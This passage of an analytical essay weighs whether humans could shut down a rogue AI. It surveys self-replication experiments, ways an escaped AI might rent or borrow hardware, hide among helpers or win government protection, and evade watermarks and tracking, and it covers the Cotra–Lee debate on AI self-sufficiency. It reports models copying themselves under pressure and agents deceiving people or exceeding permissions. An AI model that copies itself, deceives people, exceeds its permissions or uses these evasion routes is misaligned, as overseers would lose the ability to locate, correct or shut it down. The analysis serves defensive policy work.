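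Real networks would be harder to spread through than the test environments, which one expert compared to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Experts who spoke to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about self-replication. The researchers had also made sure that every target had an accelerator with enough memory for the model, which most servers on the internet lack. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one 80 GB accelerator, whereas the much stronger Kimi K3 needs a server with eight of the largest ones.

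These objections are weaker because success rates are rising quickly. Anthropic's models went from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and developers have since released much stronger models. Last spring's test on easy targets is therefore a poor guide to what today's models could do to better-defended servers.

Whether an AI would try to escape is a separate question. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which over half of the models tested attempted to copy themselves when they had access to a cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of a service that an agent has to maintain. An agent that copies itself in such a test may only be trying to keep the service running, so this is weak evidence of a wish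 to escape. In real use, METR knew of many agents that had deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish a task, but of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

### Living on borrowed or rented machines

An AI running on servers it had broken into would not need money, but it would have to go unnoticed by their owners. They would probably notice within days, so the AI would have to keep moving to other servers, risking discovery each time.

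An AI that rented machines could stay in one place longer, because a paying customer arouses less suspicion. It would need an income, though, since renting Hyperstack's 32 older cards for Kimi K3 costs about $46,000 a month. Somebody would have to buy its work, and the account would have to be in the name of a person or company. Halting chip deliveries would raise its rent.

Barnett and colleagues propose measures against this in an appendix on emergency shutdown. They would extend strict identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, from cloud providers to online financial services and websites where people sell freelance work. They also suggest searching widely for security flaws in advance, so that an AI would find fewer servers to break into. Finally, they suggest publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with a rogue AI.

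### Chips in friendly hands

An AI that owned chips through a company or a helper would still need someone to receive the server, plug it in, pay the electricity bill and replace parts.

An AI with a second server to strip for parts could probably keep eight accelerators working for five years. Its human helpers would be less reliable than the hardware, because a helper might lose interest, fall out with the AI, talk to a friend or get arrested for something else. The AI could reduce this risk by having several helpers who didn't know about each other, but each additional helper is another person who could report it.

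A halt to chip deliveries would limit such an AI's growth but might barely affect one that was content to stay small.

A government's protection would solve most of these problems for the AI. The government might want the AI's help with weapons or research, might not believe it was dangerous, or might suspect the accusation was a rival's trick. The AI would need no more capability than it takes to rent its own machines. Other countries could ask for a suspension, but only the host government could order one. Those countries could cut off the host's chip supply, but this would take years to have much effect. If the host were China, it could also replace some of the missing chips with Huawei's.

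Instead, the host could switch the AI off whenever it stopped being useful, at least while the host's own engineers controlled the machines. The AI would have a strong reason to make itself indispensable before that happened.

Other governments would also have to convince each other that the AI was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's national security advisers after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They considered correct attribution key to shaping the international response. A host government could use any doubt about who was responsible to delay for months.

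### Finding the copies

All of these responses assume that somebody can locate the AI. Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with network addresses, which can lead investigators to the machines an AI is using. If the AI had spread only to a limited number of data centres that were easy to find, they consider it relatively straightforward technically to switch those off. The legal and commercial obstacles would remain.

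They also discuss a worse case, in which many copies run on consumer hardware or a botnet, and write that finding those copies could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's text, might help identify what a rogue AI had written, as might software that recognises AI-generated text. But the program that runs the model usually adds the watermarks, so an AI running its own copy might not produce any. It would also be hard to pick out one AI's text with software that recognises AI text in general, because more than a billion people use AI systems.

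Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal computers, even if investigators found the copies. The last resorts they list for further study include cutting parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and releasing cyberweapons that spread through most of the computers the AI might use. These would harm far more people than suspending the wrong cloud customer. Barnett and colleagues also recommend fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, which could limit the damage while the search continued.

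The strongest models are less likely to hide on ordinary PCs because of the hardware they need. Kimi K3 is too big to run well on home computers, so an AI hiding there would probably have to use a much smaller and less capable model. This protection is weakening because small models keep improving. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often in the Palisade tests than Qwen3.5-122B, which has over four times as many parameters.

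Barnett and colleagues want countries to start tracking AI hardware soon, because tracking will get harder the longer they wait. They rate tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors as technically ready. These records would show where large numbers of chips went, but they could easily miss a single server resold for cash.

### Data centres without people

A data centre needs few permanent staff. A typical one provides fewer than 200 local jobs, according to a US Chamber of Commerce figure cited in Fortune (2026). Companies are automating some of this work. Michael Gale of EnterpriseDB, which sells data and AI software, told IT Brew (2026) that AI would take over repetitive tasks such as rebooting systems and leave unusual events to people.

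Unusual events such as a pump leak, a burnt-out cable or a failed transformer would end an unattended data centre. One such fault can stop thousands of chips. Building and wiring data centres takes many more people. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* names electricians, pipefitters, welders, and heating and cooling technicians among the workers needed to open any new data centre. Power plants need their own staff, and gas or coal plants also need people to extract and deliver the fuel.

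Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, discussed this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. To escape both levers, AI systems running on hardware like today's would have to operate swarms of robots that maintained the power supply, the chips and the buildings. Nobody has run even one large data centre and its power plant this way.

If cutting off cloud accounts no longer worked against an AI, halting chip supplies would be the only lever left, and a weak one. At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, about half the chips would still work after 13 years. The AI could keep the same number of copies running by cutting the compute each copy needs by about 5 percent a year, and developers have recently achieved far larger gains. Cotra expects such improvements to run out eventually, after which the AI could grow only by getting more hardware.

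To get hardware without people, an AI would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers, make the chips and build the power stations to run them. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it can do all this, meaning that it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died suddenly. No human supplier could then cut off its chips or computing power.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence breaks the approach to this point into steps. An industry reaches adequacy when machines could produce something without people, however badly. It reaches parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output. No major industry has reached even adequacy. Tractors account for most of today's harvest, for example, but they would stand idle if people stopped farming. Cotra thinks AI research may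 be close to adequacy, and that chip and power production will follow later because it requires many physical skills.

### The disagreement over when control ends

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, told the Guardian that the world is "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers, Futurism reports. On this view, control ends when the AI makes its first copy on unknown hardware. That copy can make others, and searchers can't be sure they have found them all because they don't know how many exist.

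Others think an AI will depend on human industry for far longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Cotra, who debates him there, thinks it is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five.

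Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee accepts this. They disagree mostly about robots. Lee argues that robots still handle objects much less skilfully than human hands do, use too much energy and break too often. He points to Starship, whose sidewalk robots already seemed to work well six years ago but are still not everywhere. Even after a robot can do what a person can, he expects that making 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair will take another 10 to 20 years.

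Cotra thinks that robots are held back mainly by poor software, which AI progress could fix quickly. She says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If production started at 10,000 and doubled every year, the total would be:

10,000 × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 10 million robots after 10 years

10,000 × (2^13 − 1) ≈ 82 million after 13 years

So within about a decade, even steady doubling would produce only the millions of robots that Cotra has in mind, not the 100 million or more that Lee does. Robots would also have to be built faster than they break down. Lee notes that a robot isn't economically viable if it goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out, however many the factory makes.

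They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because chip factories can't meet demand, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

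Some researchers expect physical industry to grow very fast once AI can do the thinking. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. *The industrial explosion* gives a similar rate for fully autonomous robot factories. At that rate, automated factories that started with a thousandth of today's output would take about ten years to match it, so people would have time to notice a rogue AI trying to build an economy from scratch.

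But a rogue AI might not have to build automated factories itself. In both accounts, people build them because they are profitable. Cotra likewise expects chipmakers and AI companies to race to automate their own work. A rogue AI could then take over an industry that no longer needed human workers, and neither cloud providers nor chipmakers' staff could refuse it compute or chips.

Lee makes a strong case that AI will depend on people for a long time, but this dependence offers less protection than it seems to. An AI on a hidden server relies on the electricity grid, the internet and the factory that made its chips. The workers who keep these running can't withhold their work from the AI without withholding it from everyone else, and most would not know they were helping it. People can use an AI's dependence to control it only when they can single it out, as a cloud provider can with an account.

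Dependence on human industry does limit what an AI could safely do. An AI that destroyed the industry it ran on would eventually destroy itself, and Cotra says AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would not survive either. This might not restrain an AI that planned badly or didn't care about its own survival. Cotra also thinks AI systems could take over the world and stay in control while people still did key physical work for them.

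Ladish's view has the opposite weakness. A hidden copy with eight accelerators is hard to eliminate, but so little hardware limits what it can do. To run thousands of copies or train a successor, it would need far more, and the power, purchases and people involved would make it easier to find. Even if investigators missed some copies, they could still keep the AI from becoming much more powerful, as long as suppliers and governments monitored large purchases and rentals for years. Suspending cloud accounts can therefore stop working many years before halting chip supplies does.

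An AI that told people what to do could shorten that interval. Cotra describes workers wearing head cameras and earpieces so that an AI can direct them without their needing special training. Lee agrees that this could happen a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he doubts that people would put up with it. *The industrial explosion* treats AI-directed human labour as the first phase of rapid growth and suggests it could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

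Cotra thinks an AI might need only a few thousand such workers, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the number would be much higher, because people have to be on hand in many places, such as a mine in Chile or a crawl space with a broken cable. Cotra warns that if the number fell to thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep a rogue AI going against everyone else's wishes. She wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production, count the people it can't do without, and track how that number changes.
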